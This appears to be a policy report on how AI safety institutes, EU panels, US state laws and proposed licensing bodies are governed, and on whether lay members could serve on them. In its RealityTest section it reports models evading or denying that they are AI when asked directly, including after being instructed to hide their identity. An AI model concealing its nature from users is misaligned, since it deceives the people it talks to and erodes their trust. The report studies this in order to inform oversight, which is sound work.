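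Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute in August. He had advised the government on AI and technology, helped to set up the institute and founded a start-up called Look After My Bills. By mid-2026 the chair was Ian Hogarth, whom the institute describes as a leading tech investor and entrepreneur. He must declare his private interests, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The vice-chair is Jade Leung, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was previously the institute's chief technology officer and before that led a team at OpenAI.

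Under a rule like the HFEA's, an investor who had backed AI research couldn't chair the institute. De Zoete might well count as lay, because he has advised ministers on AI rather than developed it. That would be an odd result for someone who has spent years in AI policy, and a differently worded rule could exclude him.

The institute has an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders", and its website names one member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute included at least one outsider, Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. She is about as close to a lay member as the institute has come, but no rule reserved a place for someone like her.

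The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it tests models only because companies let it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

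Ministers may soon get firmer powers through a new clause that the government proposed in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would then matter more who decides how to use these powers.

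The outsiders who question the institute are currently mostly MPs. They have to request meetings, which members of a governing board would not have to do, and they have had trouble getting them. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when the MPs would be away.

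The MPs' November report lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, the first being that there is no definition of acceptable harm. The MPs want the government to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from research, innovation and academic institutions, and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. The report's summary does not include lay members among the advisers.

### America's centre

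The US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice. It first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has remained part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, throughout.

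According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A lay member who thought American AI needed much stricter rules would therefore disagree with part of the centre's job, much as an HFEA member who opposed all embryo research would disagree with part of the HFEA's.

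The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April it hired a director and lost him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in, and Raman was still doing both jobs in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

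Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politicians could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

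CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, has no lay board. In March its chief of staff introduced its work to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, according to slides from NIST (2026). The committee's members are outsiders, many of them from industry, who advise on the agency as a whole. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) included provisions for the centre's director and for a possible study of what further authority the centre should have.

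In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency makes the most important judgement about dangerous models. In June, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

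Under the order, officials alone decide how much hacking ability justifies special treatment. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, but not for consulting anyone who might be hacked.

Vice President JD Vance made clear that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, in remarks covered by Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists dealing with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations among the force's duties. Four federal officials lead it, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vance and the treasury secretary would also be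 members. The force may consult outside groups, but only officials will take part in deciding its position.

### South Korea and Canada

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up organisations like the British one. South Korea's, which opened in 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, has a firmer legal basis because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. A minister can't close a statutory institute at will, but a statute doesn't bring in lay members unless legislators write them in. The science ministry enforces the Act and has the power over companies.

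The Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024, belongs to the federal industry department, but CIFAR, a research charity, runs one of its two research programmes. That programme's first co-directors were a computer scientist, Nicolas Papernot, and a law professor, Catherine Régis. Régis would have counted as lay under several of the medical definitions. However, CIFAR chose her as an expert on law and AI, and her job was to direct research rather than to sit on a committee as an outsider.

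### Europe's panel and forum

The European Union has written outsiders into its AI law more fully than Britain or the United States. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. From August 2026 it can fine the companies that make these models. It can also demand information, test a model and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market.

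A scientific panel of up to 60 people helps the Commission to do this. The Commission chooses the members for renewable two-year terms. They need scientific or technical expertise in AI and must be independent of every company that provides it. In the language of American ethics boards, they are unaffiliated but not lay, so a magistrate with no technical background could not apply.

The panel has more influence than an ordinary advisory group. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", so scientists make the first judgement about whether a danger is serious enough to report. The Commission may then investigate. It can also ignore the alert, but it would have to explain itself if the scientists later turned out to be right. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, and the Commission can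 appoint panel members to test a model.

The Act's advisory forum is broader. Its members must include large and small businesses, universities and civil society, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission appoints them for an initial two years. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent places, as do three bodies that write European technical standards. The forum meets at least twice a year and gives opinions when the Commission or the board of national governments asks for them, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

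A civil-society seat on the forum differs from a lay seat in two ways. The Commission has to choose the forum's members from "stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI", which excludes most of the public. A civil-society member is also there to argue for her group's view. Suppose the seat goes to a lawyer who has spent ten years at a digital rights group. She might count as lay under a rule like the HFEA's, because she has never built an AI system. But if her group opposes facial recognition and she speaks in favour of it, her colleagues can fairly complain.

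A lay member can change her mind without letting down an organisation. This matters most when a decision sets one public interest against another, such as privacy against catching criminals, because rights groups and companies have usually taken a side already. The forum's designers expect competing interests to balance one another, whereas a lay seat is meant for someone with no side to defend. The forum may be better at discovering how a rule will affect particular groups, but people who belong to no organised group have no obvious way to take part.

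### The 22-member board of 2024

The United States briefly had a national AI board with outsiders on it. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia.

By profession, the members fell into these groups:

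- 13 company executives
- 3 public officials: a governor, a mayor and the president's science adviser
- 4 leaders of civil rights or technology non-profits
- 2 researchers, one from a university and one from a think tank

Critics objected that companies selling AI would be advising the government on how to make it safe. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had deliberately left social media companies off the board, but the makers of the most advanced models were well represented. He could reasonably argue that they knew the systems best and would have to carry out much of the advice. It's harder to see why so many chief executives had to be members, since the board could have called them as witnesses.

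The board's members also included the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum. Because they came from outside the AI industry, a careless definition could have counted them as lay members. But their companies run the infrastructure the board was advising on, and they had an obvious interest in how demanding its advice was. A useful rule for AI would have to consider companies that buy AI as well as those that make it.

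The board mainly produced a set of voluntary recommendations, published in November 2024, that divided responsibility for safety among AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. Two months later Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind the board. At the same time, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, so the board's civil rights leaders and executives lost their seats after less than nine months.

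### State laws and hired evaluators

California and New York have passed binding AI rules without creating boards like those that license doctors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the governor's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general in each state can sue developers that don't comply. Neither law requires a licence to release a model or gives public members a vote on how the state treats a developer. Voters elect both attorneys general, but AI is one of many issues those officials handle, along with fraud and pollution.

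SB 53 does provide for one mixed body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Legislative leaders fill six of the seats, three for labour organisations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The remaining members are academics and technologists appointed by a state official. The legislature therefore gave people from outside the industry a say in planning the cluster, but not in overseeing AI companies.

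Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The auditors may be independent of the companies they inspect, but they are professionals and can't represent the public in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Some AI companies already admit outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks, though those examiners work for the government and the bank doesn't choose them. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies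 can remove some confidential material from what the evaluators publish. The companies chose the evaluators, and the public had no formal part in the choice.

The table covers the bodies whose membership or management is described above. "None" means no known rule reserves a seat for a lay member, even if an outsider has served.

| Body | Power over AI developers | Who runs it or sits on it | Lay seats |
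|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; tests models by agreement | Directors, a chair and vice-chair; advisers from national security and machine learning | None |
| US centre (CAISSI) | None of its own; tests models by agreement | Acting director and staff within NIST | None |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute | Research and testing; the science ministry enforces the law | Director and staff within a state-funded research institute | None |
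| Canadian AI Safety Institute | None; funds and conducts research | Officials, with researchers at CIFAR and the National Research Council | None |
| EU scientific panel | Can alert the Commission to a dangerous model; the Commission decides what to do | Up to 60 independent AI experts | None |
| EU advisory forum | None; gives opinions to the Commission and national governments | Businesses, academics, civil society and five permanent organisations | None; civil-society members speak for an interest |
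| California's regulators under SB 53 | Receive incident reports; can sue for penalties | Emergency services office and elected attorney general | None |
| CalCompute consortium | None; plans a public computing cluster | Academics, technologists, labour organisations and public-interest groups | None; six seats for labour and public-interest groups |
| New York's regulators under the RAISE Act | Oversee safety plans and incident reports; can sue for penalties | Office in the Department of Financial Services and elected attorney general | None |
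| US Homeland Security AI board, 2024–25 | None; gave voluntary advice | 13 executives, 3 officials, 4 non-profit leaders and 2 researchers | None |

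## Could lay seats work on an AI safety institute?

An institute that only tests AI and reports what it finds still has to decide what to test, what counts as a bad result and how much to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute had to make all three decisions in *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., June 2026), an evaluation of whether chatbots say they are AI when asked. The researchers asked people about times they had been unsure whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and collected 3,152 examples of what 784 people in 49 countries would say to find out. They then put the most direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models and counted how often each model plainly answered that it was an AI.

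### Six decisions behind an evaluation

Choosing which risks to study is largely a value judgement. Most of the 503 people surveyed in the UK had been unsure at some point, and about 90 per cent of the experiences they described involved customer service. Scams rarely came up, but the stakes were higher, so the researchers searched Reddit for them. A survey can show that scams are rarer than confusing chats with a bank, but not how much attention a rare and serious harm deserves.

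The institute as a whole has the same problem. It works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Staff who study chatbots' honesty aren't studying pathogens. Specialists have to estimate how likely each danger is, but they aren't typical of the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts. Of those who gave their details, 68 per cent were men and 79 per cent came from North America or Europe. A lay member in London wouldn't make that group more global, but could ask why a harm most people have experienced is ranked below one that nobody has experienced.

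Designing a test is mainly technical. The RealityTest team had to recruit fluent speakers of five languages and check the software that graded more than 1.7 million answers. Some of their choices also depended on values. They counted only an explicit admission as disclosure, so evasive answers failed as well as lies. For the main comparison they used only direct questions such as "Are you a bot?", although 31 per cent of the responses they collected took that form. Gausen and colleagues left out indirect approaches, such as asking whether the stranger was married or suggesting a video call, because these raise "thornier normative questions" about how a model should respond. A lay member could have argued that someone on a dating app who asks about a spouse deserves the truth too.

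The study also shows how little one outsider can add to this kind of design. A lay member in a meeting might have thought of five ways to ask, while the paid participants supplied thousands. Questions written by AI were far less varied than the ones people wrote. An institute that wants to know how people behave should study people rather than expect a lay member to stand in for them.

Text models identified themselves as AI in response to between 8 and 92 per cent of direct questions, depending on the model, and the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Interpreting these results is mostly a job for statisticians, and a lay member would be unlikely to improve the analysis. But a lay member might ask why the researchers used a Claude model as the grader when another Claude model got the top score. The researchers had a good answer, because the grades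 closely matched human judgements on 305 sample responses.

Values matter most in deciding whether a risk is serious. The researchers regarded a model that doesn't disclose under direct questioning as failing "a minimum standard of transparency", but their measure is an average with no pass mark. A model that discloses 92 per cent of the time may be good enough for a shop but not for a companion app used by lonely teenagers. A single instruction to hide its identity pushed even the best model's disclosure rate below 30 per cent. Someone has to decide whether to blame the company that built the model or the one that gave the instruction.

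*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept. A lay member could insist that an institute explain the risk limit it uses, though a survey would be a better guide to where the public would set it.

Decisions about publication mix technical and moral questions. For example, the RealityTest data could help scammers build bots that are harder to catch, but the researchers judged that the benefits to regulators and other scientists outweighed this risk. They released the written questions to everyone and restricted access to the voice recordings, which could be used to identify speakers or help clone their voices. An engineer can estimate how much the data would help a scammer, but a lay member is as well placed as anyone to say whether the people at risk would accept that risk in return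 for the benefits.

Ties with developers mainly create conflicts of interest. The AI Security Institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, yet the RealityTest team reported that Google's models were among the least likely to disclose. Its willingness to report this is encouraging, but it is one study, and the institute's access depends on developers' goodwill. Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. Staff who need access to future models have a reason to soften their findings. A lay member with no hope of a job in the industry could ask what the parties promised in the partnership agreement and whether the company saw the results first, but might never learn that someone had cut a paragraph.

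### Who wants outsiders involved?

People who want the UK institute to serve the public better have mostly argued about its powers and topics rather than its membership. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) called for independent research in the public interest to counterbalance research designed by and for industry. Many evaluators told the think tank that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. The think tank also thought the tests were particularly bad at measuring effects on minority groups. It wanted a law giving the UK institute access to models and their training data, and the power to block a release, but it did not propose lay seats.

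In 2025, the think tank set out five tests for a UK AI bill. One concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Lay members could have a part in that decision, but so could Parliament.

Others support wider participation in general. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, argues that outsiders reveal failures that developers miss, and that institutions whose incentives conflict with safety need external input to hold them to account. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also calls diverse perspectives necessary for successful risk assessment. Workshops and surveys could supply much of this input, but officials can choose not to hold another workshop. The advantage of a seat is that its holder sees work before publication and returns a few months later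 to find out whether anyone acted on the advice.

A lay member might also have helped when ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name in February 2025. The member could have asked them to explain in public which topics they were dropping, if any. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had promised "publicly accountable evaluations". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with less chance to challenge it. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, thought it was a rebranding, as far as he could tell. RealityTest supports Reich to some extent, since the institute was still studying companion apps and customer service a year later.

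### The case against

Lay members of the HFEA vote on licences, but an AI safety institute doesn't grant any, so a lay member there could never have a yes-or-no decision to make. Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the US institute until January 2025, described its job as giving information to policymakers who might make rules.

Advice can have consequences too, as when the Confidentiality Advisory Group asks researchers for changes. An institute could likewise send some questions to a committee and respond to its advice in writing. It would have to set up this process first, because adding a lay member to directors' informal discussions would achieve very little.

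The work is also fast and specialised. The institute recently measured how quickly models could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. Even its specialists may be falling behind, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the institute's results show models exceeding the evaluators' expertise. Explaining an attack to a lay member such as a magistrate would take time from testing the next model.

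Lay members could work on recurring questions, such as when to warn the public about a dangerous ability, rather than on individual tests. Reich, who also had no technical training, found useful work on professional norms, which he considered immature in AI compared with medicine or law, but he worked there full time. The RealityTest team finished its UK survey on 24 March and began collecting questions on 9 April, so a panel that met monthly might not have met in between. Lay members would need to see plans early or approve general rules that staff could apply without waiting for a meeting.

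A harder objection to answer is that lay members might lend credibility to a body with little power. Reich pointed out that voluntary testing suits the companies, because they can say that they aren't grading their own homework. He worried that people would mistake the US institute for a safety certifier, although it ran only a narrow range of tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2024 that three of the four main developers had not given the British institute the early access it asked for. Putting a bishop and a head teacher on the British institute's board might have reassured the public without making anyone safer.

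Lay members might notice this weakness and complain about it if they were free to speak and knew which models the institute hadn't seen. Otherwise the objection is right, and it would be better to fix the institute's access to models first. The powers that ministers proposed in October would help with that and give a lay member more to oversee.

### What could a lay member have known about the encryption flaws?

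Secrecy is another objection to lay seats, and a case from December 2026 shows how serious it is. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards built to resist quantum computers.

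The government had already known for months. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US testing centre about their unexpectedly fast progress, and that the administration had asked them to pause this work. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions.

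The table shows which information a lay member would have needed to serve on a committee advising on what to tell the public, and which would have been dangerous to share.

| Information | Would a lay member need it? | What could happen if it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics and how the researchers found it | No | Attackers could reproduce the work |
| Which kind of encryption is affected | In general terms, such as whether banks or hospitals rely on it | Attackers would know where to look |
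| How long an attack would take to develop, and how long repairs would take | Yes | Attackers would learn how much time they had |
| Who already knows, and who wants to delay an announcement | Yes | Mostly embarrassment, though thieves might learn whom to target |
| Drafts of the public warning | Yes | Confusion or panic before officials were ready |

A lay member could have been most useful in the case in the last row. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a danger can be serious without being immediate, but Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them.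 *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Anyone who read the two drafts together could have asked, without seeing the mathematics, which one a worried bank customer should believe.

A lay member would have had much less to offer on whether the research should stop. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The choice between these views depends heavily on how good foreign researchers and spies are, and a lay member would mostly have to rely on other people's judgment about that.

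The summary in the table also has weaknesses. A description detailed enough to show who might suffer could reveal which encryption had failed. For months the existence of the problem was a secret, so even a harmless-looking briefing would have needed protection. The government could have vetted a lay member, as Canada vets the parliamentarians who review its intelligence agencies. The member still couldn't have checked the claim that there was no immediate threat, and would have depended on specialists who had seen everything. It would have helped to hear from two specialists who disagreed, as the residents of Cambridge did in 1976.

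A lay seat at the US testing centre might have made no difference anyway. The centre received the companies' reports, but the NSA's fears led the administration to ask for a pause. VandeHei compared the agency's reviews of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, though it wasn't entirely clear why officials kept this quiet. If an intelligence agency makes the important choices, appointing a lay member to the more open testing centre would give a false impression of who is in charge.

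### A board, a panel or an ethics committee

A board seat would suit questions about the institute's direction and its ties with developers. The UK institute already has an advisory board, so ministers could add a lay member immediately, but that member would have no power and might see only what the directors chose to show the board. A governing board with real authority would be a much bigger change, because it would take over decisions that directors or ministers make now. Its members would also need access to the institute's most sensitive work to supervise it properly.

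A panel on research priorities and publication would suit the decisions that depend most on values. Each year it could compare the proposed studies with the harms that worry the public, and it could advise on difficult publications as they arose. For RealityTest, it might have asked for Arabic, which the study left out, or for a separate standard for companion apps. Lay members could do this without learning how to attack a network. The panel would be weakest in an emergency like the encryption case, when the institute might have to decide within days and tell as few people as possible. Staff could also follow its advice on chatbots without showing it their weapons research.

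The third option, an ethics committee, would have the narrowest job. It would also have the most precedent, because lay members already review medical research on people. The institute's studies with human participants go through ethics review. An internal committee at the institute's parent department approved RealityTest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested how well chatbots change people's political views, had approval from an Oxford University committee, a "Research Assurance board" at the institute and a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also had approval from the Oxford committee and the institute's board.

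The ethics statements in these papers don't list the committees' members, so it is unclear whether the institute's own reviewers include any lay people. US federal rules require review boards to include a non-scientist, so the MIT committee is the most likely to have had a lay member and may be the only one that did.

RealityTest suggests what a lay reviewer could have caught. The consent form told participants that only a small number of researchers would see the raw data, and that anything made public would be "aggregated" so that nobody could identify them. The researchers then published individual written answers, without names or demographic details, and offered the voice recordings to vetted outside researchers. They say that the form told participants about their plans to release the data, but the printed version doesn't mention sharing recordings outside the department. It also sends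 formal complaints to the principal researcher, who handles the original concern too. Lay members of medical committees pay close attention to consent forms and confidentiality, so one of them might well have objected to what the form said about data sharing and to its complaints procedure.

In the 2026 persuasion study, people talked to an AI or a human who tried to change their minds about UK policies or persuade them to give real money to charity. A lay reviewer could ask whether the researchers should tell participants afterwards that they had used an AI to shift their political views, and whether participants would have agreed to take part if they had known how well it worked.

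An ethics committee would not review most of the safety institute's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* notes that such committees have traditionally reviewed only research on human subjects, and a test of whether a model can hack a simulated company involves no human subjects. A committee would probably not have reviewed the cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people either, because nobody had planned to involve those people. The safety institute could widen the committee's remit to cover any test that might harm outsiders.

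The institute's review board would be the most sensible place to start with lay members. It already exists, the papers it reads are rarely classified, and it can stop or change a study before anyone takes part. If lay members proved useful there, a panel on priorities and publication could follow. A lay seat on the main board should wait until that board has decisions to make.

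## Do lay seats fit AI licensing and standard-setting bodies better?

A lay member of a licensing body would vote on whether a company may release an AI system, which a lay member of a testing institute cannot do. Neither Britain nor the United States has a law requiring such a licence. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### An application, criteria and reasons

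On paper, AI licensing looks much like embryo licensing. The HFEA judges a laboratory's project against written criteria and gives reasons for its decision. A laboratory that is refused can ask an appeals committee to reconsider, then appeal to the High Court on a point of law. Similarly, a company could apply to an AI licensing body to release a model, members would compare the model's test results with a published limit, and the company could challenge a refusal.

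This procedure helps lay members because it gives them a specific file to read and a set test to judge the evidence against. If the committee must give reasons, a specialist can't win an argument just by insisting that the model is fine.

Lay seats suit America's voluntary arrangement less well. The White House finalised its framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether officials had followed it.

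Lay votes make more sense if licensing AI is like approving a drug than if it is like certifying an aircraft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. Officials and engineers certify aircraft without lay members, and few people object, because passengers and engineers agree on what a wing should do. Patients can reasonably disagree with doctors about whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, which is why the FDA asks some patients for their views.

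### How AI differs from embryo research

Parliament set the 14-day limit and other rules before the HFEA considered its first application, but an AI law could leave much more open. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). Under the draft, a developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Catastrophic risks would include a material risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Government-licensed private organisations would assess whether the precautions were good enough.

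Suppose a model is likely to save 100 lives a year through better medicine, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it in an attack that kills 20,000 people. The expected loss is 20 lives a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 200 lives a year and it fails. Serious experts could hold either estimate, because there is no long record of such attacks to calculate the odds from.

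A lay member can't tell which estimate is right, which is the best argument against giving lay members a vote on a model's release. But the calculation also assumes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of 20,000 deaths is no worse than 20 certain deaths, and it leaves out whether the people at risk are the ones who benefit. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle either question, or how cautious to be when the experts disagree. That last question was much of what the residents of Cambridge had to decide in 1976.

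The lack of legal limits is a reason to involve people from outside the field, but not to leave every decision to appointees. Voters can remove a legislator who sets the wrong limit, but they can't remove a lay member. It would be better for legislators to decide which outcomes no licence may risk, and for a body with lay members to apply that decision.

Speed is another problem. A research licence from the HFEA can last three years because the experiment stays much the same. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that AI developers update their models almost weekly. A committee that met monthly might approve a model that its developer had already changed several times. Ball, a policy researcher, proposes regulating the company instead of the model. A company licence would resemble the HFEA's licences for clinics, which cover years of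 treatment without a vote on each patient, and part-time members could handle that workload.

The small number of developers strengthens the case for lay votes. The HFEA licenses more than a hundred clinics and laboratories, but only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI. A single refusal could cost one of them billions, and many of the specialists qualified to judge its application will have worked there or may want to. Lay members without such ties would be more valuable than they are in fertility medicine. They would have fewer applications to read, but also less practice and fewer past decisions to guide them.

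Lay members of AI licensing bodies have a weaker claim to represent the people affected than lay members of embryo research regulators. An embryo in a licensed experiment stays in the laboratory, but a model released in California can be used in Nairobi the same day, and lay members from California can't speak for Kenyans. They may not even be able to protect Californians, because a foreign competitor could release a similar model. They can still be independent of the applicant, which is the better reason for appointing them.

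These differences favour giving lay members a vote on the limits and on a company's licence, and leaving individual updates to staff.

### Who would sit on the proposed bodies?

Ball proposes that a government commission license private organisations, which would write safety standards, audit developers once a year and certify those that complied. Developers could choose whether to join. If a customer misused a certified developer's model and hurt someone, the victim could not sue the developer for compensation unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private organisation ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection. Ball hopes this would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

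The commission would include the heads of relevant agencies, such as NIST, and people chosen by Congress and the president. Ball would prefer those chosen to come from outside government, for example from universities. He doesn't propose lay seats. A lay member would have little to do on this commission, because he wants it to consider only whether private organisations that apply to certify developers have the technical ability to do so. Those organisations would decide how safe is safe enough. To keep them independent, Ball suggests measures such as barring people with recent industry experience from their boards, but he doesn't suggest adding members of the public.

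His scheme would also take a decision away from ordinary people. When a victim sues now, a jury may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Ball worries that judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first standards for AI. He has a point, since juries can award very different sums for similar injuries, and few cases reach a jury anyway. But jurors have no stake in the industry, so if a law sidelines them, there is good reason to put lay members on the certifiers' boards.

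California considered something closer to lay seats and then dropped it. The bill, SB 813, had the backing of Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The June 2026 version would have created a commission of seven to write standards for auditing AI. The governor would have appointed five of them:

- a representative of an AI business with more than 100 workers
- a representative of a smaller AI business
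- an academic who had researched AI safety
- someone to represent civil society
- someone to represent workers

The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose, would have taken the other two seats. Under a rule like the HFEA's, four of the seven members could easily have counted as lay. The accountancy board has a majority of public members, so its president might have been a lay member of that board. But the civil-society and worker members would have represented particular interests, like their counterparts on the EU's advisory forum.

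The commission would have faced many questions that a non-specialist could judge. Its stricter standards had to cover whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people it affected, and how likely and severe the harm might be.

The governor signed a different version on 9 September, without the commission. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". It must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It has to consult consumer, labour and civil-society groups only "as appropriate", so the public has no guaranteed place.

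The loss is smaller than it looks, because the working groups only advise and the law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. Juries also keep their role, since a court can consider an audit but the audit doesn't decide the case. A companion law requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association opposed them for creating a separate regime in California.

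Stronger bills are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to embryo licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Rep. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on private verifiers. In its July version, a single official appointed by the commerce secretary would license the verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

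| Proposal | What it would approve | Who would decide | Seats for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework, 2025 | Private certifiers, which would then certify developers | Commission of agency heads and appointees | Some appointees from outside government, such as academics; no lay seat |
| California's SB 813, June 2026 version | Set standards for auditors and criteria for approving them | Commission of seven | One for civil society and one for workers |
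| California's SB 813, as signed | Expert auditors | State agency | None; consultation "as appropriate" |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Private verifiers | One Commerce Department official | None known |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | Regulator in the Commerce Department | None known |
| SAFE AI Act | No licence, but the government could block a release | Commerce secretary, using government evaluators | None known |

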